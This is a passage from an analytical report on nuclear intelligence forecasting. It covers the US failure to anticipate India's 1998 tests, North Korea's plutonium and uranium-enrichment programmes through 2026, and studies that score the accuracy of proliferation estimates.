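Clark thinks the photograph from the 1995 protest gave India an excellent understanding of the signs that American analysts relied on. Jeremiah thought the harm was smaller, saying that "we probably did suffer a little bit" from what the ambassador and the press had disclosed. He still defended the disclosure because he thought that it had probably averted a test and that intelligence is useful only if somebody acts on it.

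### What the satellites saw and nobody read

Even without an American photograph, India could have known when the satellites were coming, because hobbyists posted their orbits online. They had tracked the satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars. Thomson used these public orbits to work out when five American satellites, three with cameras and two with radar, could have seen Pokhran between 6 and 11 May. He found gaps in coverage of between three and almost eight hours, usually two a day. India fired its devices on 11 May, about an hour and three-quarters after one satellite had left and two and a half hours before the next arrived.

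That timing may have been deliberate, but the gaps Thomson lists add up to about half of the period, so a test at a random moment would have had a roughly even chance of falling into one. There was little reason to hide the hour of the explosion, since seismographs would register it. The gaps were more useful during the preparations, when they gave crews several hours at a time to move people and equipment unseen. A trench or a cable would still appear in the next picture unless someone covered it up.

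There were probably visible signs that India was preparing to test. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts and three assistants spend five days on all the material about the area, and they could piece together signs that might have led to the right conclusion. Before the tests, only one analyst had regularly covered the subject. The United States watched Pokhran on what Best calls a "regular, but not constant" basis, and far more pictures came in than anyone had time to examine. Jeremiah said "an awful lot of stuff" was left "on the cutting room floor". Diamond reports that the first clear indications emerged late on the Sunday night before the tests, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert.

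Best thinks politics causes the imbalance, because an agency can justify an expensive satellite more easily than the salaries of people to study its pictures. The complaint was old. Richelson's collection includes a January 1975 memo listing recommendations from several inquiries into intelligence failures, including the one into India's first test. One recommendation was to make sure that interpreters examined the images analysts had requested.

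Even with more analysts, the United States might still have missed the tests. Pokhran had been busy since the early 1990s and close to ready since 1995, so the final preparations added only a little to the usual activity. Jeremiah told reporters that the difficulty was judging how unusual the final few days were. An analyst who took every burst of activity as a sign of a coming test would have been wrong in 1995 and again in 1996.

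### Why a test seemed irrational

Jeremiah mainly criticized what he called an "underlying mindset" among policymakers as well as intelligence officers. They assumed that the BJP, like a Western party, would back away from its campaign positions once in office. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits to conduct a test. But Vajpayee had lost power after less than two weeks in 1996, and Jeremiah thought the party had learned from this to move fast.

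Best compares this with Pearl Harbor and the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In each case, he writes, analysts ignored the evidence partly because the act seemed to them illogical and self-defeating. India's test was arguably less strange than either. Fair reconstructs India's reasoning as a comparison between testing now and testing later. As long as India could test later, it lost little by waiting. But in 1995 the members of the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely, and negotiations were under way for a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Indian scientists came to believe that a review conference in September 1999 would permanently end their chance to test. The treaties meant to restrain India had therefore given it a reason to test sooner. Sanctions would also hurt more as the economy opened up.

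American officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 remembered that India was worried about the conference, but all of them had discounted that worry. They had relied on the threat of sanctions and the promise of more trade and a presidential visit, and their success in 1995 had made them more confident. One official still could not understand why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising".

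Fair suggests that these pressures might have led a government without the BJP to test as well, but that seems doubtful. Gujral also had limited time left to test in October 1997, and the devices were apparently ready, yet he said no. The pressures help explain why the scientists were so insistent, but the scientists got their way only after the government changed. The change of government was also the one large change that anyone in Washington could read about in a newspaper.

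The analysts had some grounds for their view. India had approached a test several times in three years and stopped each time, and in April 1998 its ministers were saying that it would stop again. Jeremiah rejected a reporter's suggestion that there had been "very strong indications" that India would test. Even so, an assessment from the Federation of American Scientists (1998) argues persuasively that anyone who took the manifesto seriously should have thought a test more likely and expected India to hide the preparations. A lack of visible activity would then have been only weak evidence that nothing was going on, and a reason to assign more people to examine the pictures, as Jeremiah thought the agencies should have done when the BJP took office. The thin coverage followed from the mistaken judgement about India's intentions.

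### A known capability and an unknown date

The United States had strategic warning of an Indian bomb a generation before the 1998 tests. Best writes that specialists had known since 1974 that India could explode a nuclear device at any time. According to Gertz's Washington Times report, *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, the CIA told Congress in 1997 that India could assemble a small number of weapons at short notice. American agencies also knew where the test site was and that Vajpayee had wanted to use it.

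They lacked tactical warning, because they did not know that he had made the decision on 8 April or that the scientists would carry it out on 11 May. A State Department official told Fair that the surprise was "tactical, but not strategic", and she agrees. This is a little too lenient, because by her own account Washington had also misjudged how India's reasons for testing were changing, which is a larger mistake than missing a date. But the distinction explains how the tests could still come as a shock after forty years of observation. India had done the slow work long before, and the only remaining steps were a political decision by a handful of people and less than five weeks of preparation at a site that was already in good order.

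Even after the tests, outsiders could not confirm all of India's claims. According to Burr, foreign seismic stations did not register the two tests that India said it conducted on 13 May. India put the total yield of the first three tests at slightly over 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15.

### Would a warning have stopped the tests?

John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Gertz that, with advance notice, American policymakers could have taken diplomatic or other steps to prevent the tests. The example of 1995 supports his view. Jeremiah believed that pressure had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996, but he answered "Personal opinion, no" when asked whether better intelligence could have helped avert them again in 1998.

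Many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed with him. A diplomat with long experience of South Asia told her that India wanted the bomb for strategic reasons that the United States was unwilling to address, such as China's help to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Officials who missed the tests had an interest in believing that this made no difference, but the differences between Rao and Vajpayee support their view. Rao was torn about testing and afraid of sanctions, so a protest pushed him towards a choice he was already inclined to make. Vajpayee had approved a test twice, had campaigned on nuclear weapons and had taken American anger into account.

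Pakistan's tests offer a rough check on whether earlier warning would have helped the United States stop India. Gertz's sources expected Pakistan to answer India with tests of its own, and this time American intelligence saw them coming. In Nautilus Institute's *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28* (1998), a Pentagon spokesman said that the United States had monitored the preparations "very, very closely" and that Clinton had spoken to Sharif about five times. Pakistan still tested on 28 May, and again on 30 May. This shows that a government can have excellent tactical warning and still fail to prevent a test. It does not prove that Vajpayee would have tested despite similar calls, because Pakistan was under more pressure than India had been, with a rival next door that had just tested.

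Warning might have been more useful for dealing with Pakistan. Clinton announced sanctions on India on 13 May and applied the same ones to Pakistan on 30 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Fair found that the United States had no plan for what to do if India tested and had prepared nothing to reassure Pakistan so it would feel less need to respond. Officials had run many war games about an India-Pakistan conflict, but those she interviewed knew of none that began with an Indian test. A few weeks' notice would have given them time to prepare an offer to Sharif, though he might well have refused it. They could also have drawn up such a plan years earlier, since that required only the strategic warning they already had.

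## How did North Korea build a nuclear arsenal under inspection and sanctions?

Unlike India, North Korea joined the NPT, in December 1985. IAEA inspectors first checked its declaration in May 1992, and by July they had evidence that it was false. Foreign governments therefore knew about North Korea's plutonium fourteen years before its first nuclear test, but they knew much less about its uranium.

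### The declaration of 1992

Most of North Korea's known nuclear plants are at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the Soviet Union reportedly made NPT membership a condition for selling North Korea power reactors. The reactors never arrived. The treaty allowed eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

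North Korea's first declaration surprised the IAEA, which had officially known only of a small Soviet research reactor and a related test assembly. The country listed a 5-megawatt reactor it had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. The reactors were the type Britain had used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. The 50-megawatt reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten weapons.

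North Korean officials showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it was all they had, from a single reprocessing run in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and after separation one of those isotopes decays into another element at a known rate. A laboratory can therefore estimate what sort of fuel a sample came from and when it was separated. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. The agency concluded that there had been several runs and that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but it could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

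North Korea explained, in a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated at a conference on the treaty, that solution from a basic extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank. That might explain the odd waste, but not why the plutonium did not match the fuel it supposedly came from.

Samples from the waste stores could have settled the matter. American satellite photographs showed two likely stores that North Korea had not declared, and Fischer writes that it had disguised them with trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another floor below ground. North Korea refused further access, saying the sites were military and that the agency was using intelligence from a third country.

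In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site. North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which voted in May to "invite" North Korea to comply. China and Pakistan abstained.

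### What the Agreed Framework froze and left out

In June 1993, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The dispute then moved to the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor. By measuring the rods as they came out, inspectors could have reconstructed the history of the core and learned whether North Korea had secretly removed fuel before. In May 1994, the operators unloaded the rods quickly and in no useful order, which made that reconstruction virtually impossible.

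On 16 June the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. The next day former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang, where he found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, open to a deal. Kim died soon afterwards, but the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, let the IAEA verify the freeze, and eventually dismantle them all. The used fuel would stay in storage. In return, the United States would organise the financing and supply of two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapon plutonium, with a target date of 2003. The new reactors would cost about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half. The United States also promised to supply heavy oil in the meantime. Both countries promised to move towards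 diplomatic relations.

Inspectors would not enter the two suspected waste stores until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. According to Fischer, the United States could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not the separation of more.

The deal's main terms also covered only known plants. The deal did require North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 agreement with South Korea, which banned enrichment and reprocessing. But the deal hardly strengthened the IAEA's inspection rights, so the agency had no practical way to look for a hidden enrichment plant.

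### Enrichment and the confrontation of 2002

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that North Korea probably began work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but sped it up only in the 1990s, through its dealings with A. Q. Khan. Arms Control Wonk's *a new enrichment plant at yongbyon* says Khan traded centrifuges for North Korean Nodong missiles. The centrifuges were P2s, Pakistani copies of a European design, with steel rotors that spin faster than the aluminium ones in Khan's earlier model.

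American agencies suspected an enrichment programme by the late 1990s. In October 2002 the Bush administration confronted North Korea about it. American officials said afterwards that North Korea had admitted to the programme, but North Korea denied doing so. The Agreed Framework collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

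North Korea also reprocessed the fuel rods that had been in storage since 1994. When Hecker first visited Yongbyon in January 2004, his hosts showed him a piece of the resulting plutonium metal. North Korea later used plutonium from those rods in a nuclear test. It shut the reactor down again in July 2007 after new negotiations, but those talks also collapsed. In 2009 it expelled the inspectors again, and they have not returned.

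### The hall Hecker saw

On all six of Hecker's earlier trips to North Korea, officials had denied that the country enriched uranium. On 12 November 2010 they took him and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, to a building in Yongbyon's fuel fabrication area. He expected to see a few small groups of centrifuges at most. He saw two halls from a second-floor window, each about 50 metres long, with closely spaced rows of centrifuges running their entire length. The control room had flat-screen monitors, and he thought it would have fitted into any modern American plant.

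Under persistent questioning, the chief process engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, which are sets of centrifuges connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further. He put its capacity at 8,000 separative work units (SWU, a measure of isotope separation) a year. That comes to 4 SWU per machine, about what a P2 centrifuge should achieve. Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched reactor fuel a year or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium.

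Hecker's hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods. If the dates were right, North Korea had installed 2,000 advanced centrifuges in about nineteen months. Iran had needed some twenty years to procure, build and run cascades of that size. Even the simple machines in Kemp's study took, on average, longer than nineteen months to develop. North Korean engineers must therefore have learned to build and run centrifuges somewhere else before 2009.

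Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He also could not check North Korea's claim that it had made every part itself, which is hard to reconcile with evidence of purchases from companies in China. But there were more machines than he and most other analysts had thought possible. Hecker (2010) wrote the following month that the programme's existence had not surprised him, but that its size and sophistication had "stunned" him.

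He was inclined to believe that the plant was mainly for civilian power, since he also saw the foundations of a small light-water reactor that would need such fuel. That now looks too hopeful, though North Korea did eventually finish the reactor. Foreign analysts watched the site constantly but had not noticed this plant in the middle of it, so he also feared that another plant of equal or greater size was making uranium for bombs elsewhere. That conclusion has held up better.

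### Kangson

The most likely candidate for another enrichment plant was Kangson, on the south-eastern outskirts of Pyongyang, which American intelligence had long suspected, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA*. For years, the evidence was the appearance of the buildings. In June 2024 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said only that the complex resembled the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. He also reported that North Korea had begun building a large annex at Kangson that February.

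In September 2024 North Korean media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges at an unnamed site. Outside analysts can compare the interiors in pictures like these with satellite images of the buildings. Arms Control Wonk now estimates that the main hall at Kangson has 3,936 centrifuges and can make about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, well above Hecker's figure for the hall he visited. Analysts also believe there is a third site, at Kusong.

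### Was the Agreed Framework worth it?

The argument for the deal is that it limited North Korea's plutonium. If the 50-megawatt reactor had started on time in 1995 and run as designed until the end of 2002, it would have made roughly 280 to 350 kg. That is an upper limit, because North Korea might well have finished the reactor late or run it badly. Even half that amount, though, would have been several times the country's entire stock in 2010, which Hecker put at 24 to 42 kg, enough for four to eight simple weapons. The freeze also had an effect that outlasted the agreement. After eight years without work, the two large reactors were beyond saving, and on his 2010 visit Hecker saw cranes taking the 50-megawatt one apart.

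Some American critics objected from the start. As Fischer summarises them, they thought North Korea was getting modern reactors, oil and progress towards recognition for giving up some obsolete plant and activities it should never have begun. They feared that other states would follow its example. Supporters answered that the deal did not depend on trust, since the IAEA would verify the freeze and the benefits would stop if North Korea cheated. Verification worked at the frozen plants, but North Korea cheated elsewhere by pursuing enrichment, trading with Khan while its partners were shipping oil and preparing to build the reactors.

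It is fair to say that North Korea used those years as cover for enrichment, but the United States would not necessarily have done better without a deal. If Hecker is right that the enrichment effort began before the agreement, North Korea would probably have pursued it anyway, while also running three plutonium reactors. Fischer notes that none of the critics in 1994 seemed able to offer a credible alternative.

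In 2002 the two governments let the whole agreement collapse over the enrichment programme, which ended the freeze on the plutonium in the stored rods. That plutonium was closer to becoming a bomb, because it already existed, while North Korea was apparently still importing centrifuge parts. Perhaps Washington could have pressed North Korea on enrichment while keeping the freeze in place, but continuing to send oil to a government it believed, correctly, to be cheating would have been hard to defend at home.

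### Six tests and a missile

North Korea has exploded six nuclear devices, all underground at Punggye-ri in the north-east. Outsiders estimate the yields from seismic readings, which leave wide margins:

- 9 October 2006: less than 1 kiloton
- 25 May 2009: a few kilotons
- 12 February 2013: several kilotons, perhaps more than 10
- 6 January 2016: about the same as in 2013
- 9 September 2016: 10 kilotons or more
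- 3 September 2017: 100 to 370 kilotons, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. North Korea said the device it tested in 2017 was a hydrogen bomb for an intercontinental missile. In 2018 it announced an end to testing and blew up the entrances to two test tunnels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). North Korea began restoring the tunnels in 2022, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that it could test again whenever it chose.

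The missiles came as more of a surprise than the bombs. Advisers reportedly told President Trump that he would have at least four years to slow or stop the development of a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea successfully tested two types of intercontinental missile in 2017, his first year in office. Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, argued in Good Authority that this was a smaller intelligence failure than it seemed. American agencies had been warning for decades that North Korean missiles would be able to reach the mainland at about this time, which he called a success of strategic warning. He considered it a failure of tactical warning that they missed the program's quarter-by-quarter progress.

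It was clear where the programme was heading, but the forecast misjudged its pace by several years. That is a different kind of mistake from missing the date of one launch, because an administration that thinks it has four years will plan its sanctions and negotiations accordingly. The forecast may have been less wrong than it appears, since a test flight does not prove that a warhead would survive the descent through the atmosphere, and the missiles of 2017 may not have been usable weapons yet.

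### The programme in 2026

On 3 June 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a new enrichment plant and said that North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Analysts at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, had already been following the building on satellite images since work began in December 2024, and by June 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it resembled the plant at Kangson. In 2010 North Korea had hidden its centrifuges in an old workshop, but this plant was a new building close to a known one, with a design that analysts had learned to recognise.

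The IAEA confirmed the site in a report dated 28 August by comparing photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images taken during construction. The two-storey building at Yongbyon can hold up to 28 cascades, and the Kangson annex seems to have started operating in January (Reuters in Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*). In November Grossi said that North Korea had put up another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in about six weeks (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

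It is harder to determine how many centrifuges the new plant holds than to locate it. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimates about 4,600. VERTIC, a London group that specialises in verification, estimates about 9,184, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. Both estimates assume 28 cascades, but the lower one assumes 164 centrifuges in each and the higher one 328. At the output per centrifuge that Hecker used, the plant would produce about 90 kg of highly enriched uranium a year under the lower estimate and about 180 kg under the higher one.

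VERTIC itself estimates that the new plant can produce 160 kg a year. It puts the country's total capacity, including the older halls, at about 375 kg a year, as reported in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That total is roughly thirteen of the IAEA's significant quantities and more than nine times what Hecker calculated for the hall he saw in 2010.

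| | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 56–70 kg | Institute for Science and International Security |
| Highly enriched uranium | about 2,100 kg | VERTIC analyst, in Straight Arrow News |
| Assembled warheads, January 2026 | about 60 | Kristensen and Korda |
| Warheads the material could supply | at least 90 | Kristensen and Korda |

Most of the arsenal's potential growth therefore comes from uranium enrichment, which the Agreed Framework did not freeze. Plutonium production continues too. The 5-megawatt reactor was still running in mid-2026, according to *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026). In April, Grossi also reported more activity at the reprocessing plant and the light-water reactor (Euronews, 2026).

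A South Korean analyst quoted in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* puts the arsenal far higher, at up to 131 uranium weapons and 19 plutonium ones. Dividing 2,100 kg of uranium among 131 weapons would leave about 16 kg for each, well below the IAEA's planning figure. The gap between 60 and 150 weapons could therefore come largely from assumptions, which nobody outside the country can check, about how much material a North Korean bomb needs and how much of the stock has gone into bombs.

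### Why nobody stopped it

In 1994 North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, and the United States knew which buildings mattered to its nuclear program. An attack might have destroyed the reactor, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and North Korea was threatening war over sanctions alone. Fischer writes that most of the world greeted the Agreed Framework with relief because it had averted a second Korean war. By 2010 North Korea had tested two bombs, and Hecker considered a military attack "out of the question".

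He also called tighter sanctions a dead end, partly because he had seen the economy in Pyongyang improving. North Korea's leaders, unlike Narasimha Rao in India, do not have to worry about losing an election because of sanctions, and American intelligence agencies believe that Kim sees nuclear weapons as guaranteeing his regime's survival. Such a government will endure a great deal of hardship before it gives up its weapons. North Korea did bargain over plutonium in 1994, when it had little or nothing to give up except future production.

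Sanctions also depend on North Korea's neighbours. China abstained when the Security Council first took up the matter in 1993. Chinese companies later sold North Korea enrichment equipment, according to research that Hecker cites. The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Pyongyang on 8 June 2026, five days after Kim showed off the new plant, and praised an "invincible friendship". Russia has become a supplier too. The commander of US forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was sharing more nuclear and missile-related technology in return for North Korean help in its war against Ukraine.

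Finally, enrichment changed what a deal or an attack would have to cover. In 1994 negotiators could list the plants to freeze, and inspectors could see whether the reactor was running. A similar list today would include at least Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, and 38 North says there may be other enrichment plants that nobody has publicly identified. An attacker would also have to find any hidden plants, and North Korea could retaliate with the warheads it already has.

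## How accurate have forecasts of nuclear proliferation been?

The surprises in India and North Korea are well known because forecasting failures lead to inquiries, while correct forecasts, such as that Norway would not build a bomb, do not. Several researchers have therefore gone through declassified estimates and scored both the successes and the failures. Some found that American agencies were nearly always right, and others that the agencies raised false alarms for decades. They disagree largely because they scored different kinds of forecast.

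### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946 American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that later revisions made this forecast "more precise but less accurate". By July 1948 analysts were giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. In a version of the estimate published by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they also admitted that they could not determine how far the project had got. The CIA repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to Burr, CIA analysts were so cut off from scientific intelligence that they issued the 1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

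The forecast depended mainly on uranium. The United States and Britain controlled the world's rich ore, and analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. They also assumed that the Soviet project would move no faster than the American one had. But they had evidence that the reserves were larger than they estimated. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a factory near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of the calcium a year. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that so much of it could have had no other purpose. The analysts kept their date because they reasoned that the Soviet Union lacked the ore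 for a project of that size, but Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals.

General Groves of the Manhattan Project was further off, predicting that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces his confidence to conversations with American industrialists. A manager at DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told Groves that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plutonium plant like the American one. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job the way you did it. British intelligence also based its forecast on uranium, but it predicted a bomb by January 1951 and was off by only sixteen months.

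US officials did not doubt that Stalin wanted a bomb, but analysts misjudged how fast he was getting one. Estimating the speed of a weapons program takes a different skill from judging whether a government wants a bomb.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

A single forecast is hard to grade. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, points out that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts and check how often they came true.

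*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) covers the accuracy of close to 200 American judgments about whether particular countries intended to get nuclear weapons. The judgments come from National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966, which gave the joint view of the American intelligence agencies and normally looked ten years ahead. Miller counted a judgment as right if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the forecast period, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Close to 80% were right. Another 54 statements were too vague to score, because they said only that a country "could" or "might" want the bomb.

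Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows forecast accuracy rising from 39% for 1957 to 56% for 1958 and 92% for 1960, then staying above 80%.

The analysts' 80% accuracy compares with about 63% for a forecaster who always answered "no", going by the totals in the appendix. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts did worse than that forecaster would have done, at 49% against 58%, but in the 1960s they did much better, at 87% against 64%. Their errors also shifted from mostly false alarms to mostly misses. In the two early years they made 18 false alarms and missed 4 cases, while from 1960 to 1966 they made 8 false alarms and missed 13. The predictions they treated as certain became more reliable, with 29 of 31 coming true in the 1960s, compared with only 6 of 14 in the 1950s. Even in that later decade, 3 of the 35 things they had ruled out happened.

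Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures, and the appendix makes a good case against several other explanations for the improvement. The improvement came before President Kennedy, who cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, took office in 1961. The new Corona spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed nuclear sites in places such as China, India and Israel, while the judgments that improved most were about Japan, Canada and Western Europe.

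Those were also countries where American officials could ask people directly. Jonas Schneider's *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2020), which covers the same estimates and some later ones, reports that an internal review in 1958 found reporting on foreign politics too thin, and that the State Department then asked its embassies for more. Diplomats and soldiers stationed in allied countries could supply it. Miller's figures are therefore good evidence that an agency can learn to forecast what allies will do, but weaker evidence about closed and hostile states.

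Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Even a competent service could fall far behind. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence told a minister in 1985 that the press was reporting Israeli nuclear weapons but that the service had not yet found proof.

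Agencies' mistakes were usually underestimates, which Bollfrass found had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Agencies made more errors about large, complex programmes and about those that relied heavily on imports, even though one might expect foreign purchases to reveal a programme. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buying parts for years and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Estimates were better where IAEA inspections were stricter, possibly because inspectors make secret work harder to conceal even when they visit only declared plants. But states that accept strict inspections may also have less to hide, which could explain part of the difference.

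### Intentions, progress and the number of nuclear states

Schneider's own results look much worse for the agencies. He compared the predictions in twelve declassified American assessments of worldwide proliferation, written between 1957 and 1991, with what states later did. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and three slightly underestimated it. None was right about every programme. The estimates of the 1960s were the best, but from the mid-1970s the agencies went back to predicting far too many nuclear states.

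Forecasts can be mostly right, as Miller's 80% and Bollfrass's 90% indicate, and still predict too many nuclear states, because few countries ever build a bomb. Miller scores 89% of the 1974 estimate's judgments as right, while Schneider treats the estimate as the start of the new alarmism, and both can be correct. Suppose an estimate covers thirty countries, one of which will get nuclear weapons, and it names that country and three others. It is right about 27 of the 30, or 90%, but it predicts four times as many nuclear states as there will be.

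Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rules. Miller marks 15 of 18 judgments about India as right, while Schneider singles out India as the country that analysts kept overestimating in the 1960s. Miller scored judgments about intentions, relying mainly on a list of the years in which each state was pursuing a weapon. Schneider notes that the 1964 and 1966 estimates predicted that India would soon build one, which it did not. When a state pursues a weapon but stops before building one, the same forecast can therefore count as right in one study and wrong in the other.

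Bollfrass included judgments about what states had already done or were doing at the time. These are usually easier to get right than predictions about the next ten years, which probably explains much of why his figure is higher.

Assessments of a country's intentions and of its progress can also change separately within a single case. In 2007 American agencies announced that Iran had halted its work on weapons four years earlier. *Behind Iran's Nuclear Weapons “Halt”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2008) notes that the agencies had greatly changed their view of Iran's intentions but hardly changed their view of its capabilities.

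Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount also studied progress. Their 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation*, later revised for publication, looked at sixteen states thought to have tried for a bomb and found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports Montgomery's count as nine overestimates, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Bollfrass finds nearly the opposite, and the difference between intentions and progress cannot explain the conflict.

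Part of the answer may be that an agency can underestimate what a state has now while overestimating how soon it will have a weapon. In India's case, analysts in the 1960s expected a bomb too early, then failed to foresee the 1974 test. A study can count both mistakes if it scores every estimate, but not if it gives each country one overall verdict.

Later evidence can also change the verdict on a forecast. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American warnings of 2002 that North Korea had a serious enrichment programme, and Koch presents those warnings as an example of exaggeration. That November, Hecker's hosts at Yongbyon showed him 2,000 centrifuges. His visit makes the warnings a poor example of an overestimate, although it does not establish how far the programme had got by 2002.

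Forecasters have been more reliable about which countries might get nuclear weapons than about when. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts by governments and independent experts and found that every country that eventually got nuclear weapons had been listed as a candidate. But so had many that never did, and the predicted dates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. The agencies could also badly misjudge the output of a programme they knew about. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but the actual number was four.

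### Why the estimates went wrong

Schneider blames most of the false alarms on a lack of evidence about intentions. Analysts who cannot find out whether a government wants a bomb still know what reactors and laboratories it has, and they begin to treat the ability to build one as a sign of intent. An official review in 1985 found much the same fault, with analysts projecting technical progress forward as though every state that could build a bomb eventually would. In 1974, for example, they had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's plans but predicted that it would probably have a bomb by the mid-1980s.

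Montgomery and Mount put more weight on politics. They argue that the policies of the government receiving the estimates were the main source of distortion, although habits within the agencies contributed. Montgomery noticed that warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations with Washington got worse. But alarming intelligence can also worsen relations, so the timing alone is weak evidence that politics shaped the warnings. Yusuf found no cases of agencies adjusting their estimates to suit a policy. Schneider's explanation seems stronger for the Cold War estimates because it also accounts for the years when they were accurate. Forecasts about allies improved once the agencies had better information on what those allies wanted.

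Some predictions may have been wrong only because governments acted on them. In 1965 a committee advising President Johnson warned that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly after China's first test, which helped persuade him to seek the treaty that became the NPT. Similar fears after India's test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Schneider tried to allow for governments' responses and still found that the agencies had usually predicted too many nuclear states.

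The false alarm over Iraq did far more harm. American agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2002 they judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding it. The United States and its allies invaded the following year. Investigators then found that Iraq had made no attempt to restore its nuclear capability after 1991. Bollfrass calls the 2002 judgement a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimates.

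The agencies had received evidence to the contrary. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and said that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. An essay in E-International Relations argues that analysts were by then so sure of Iraq's guilt that they demanded proof that the weapons did not exist. Such proof is almost impossible to give, because inspectors might find nothing either because Iraq had no weapons or because it had hidden them well. To judge which was more likely, analysts had to estimate the chance that inspectors would find a real programme.

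### What silence proves

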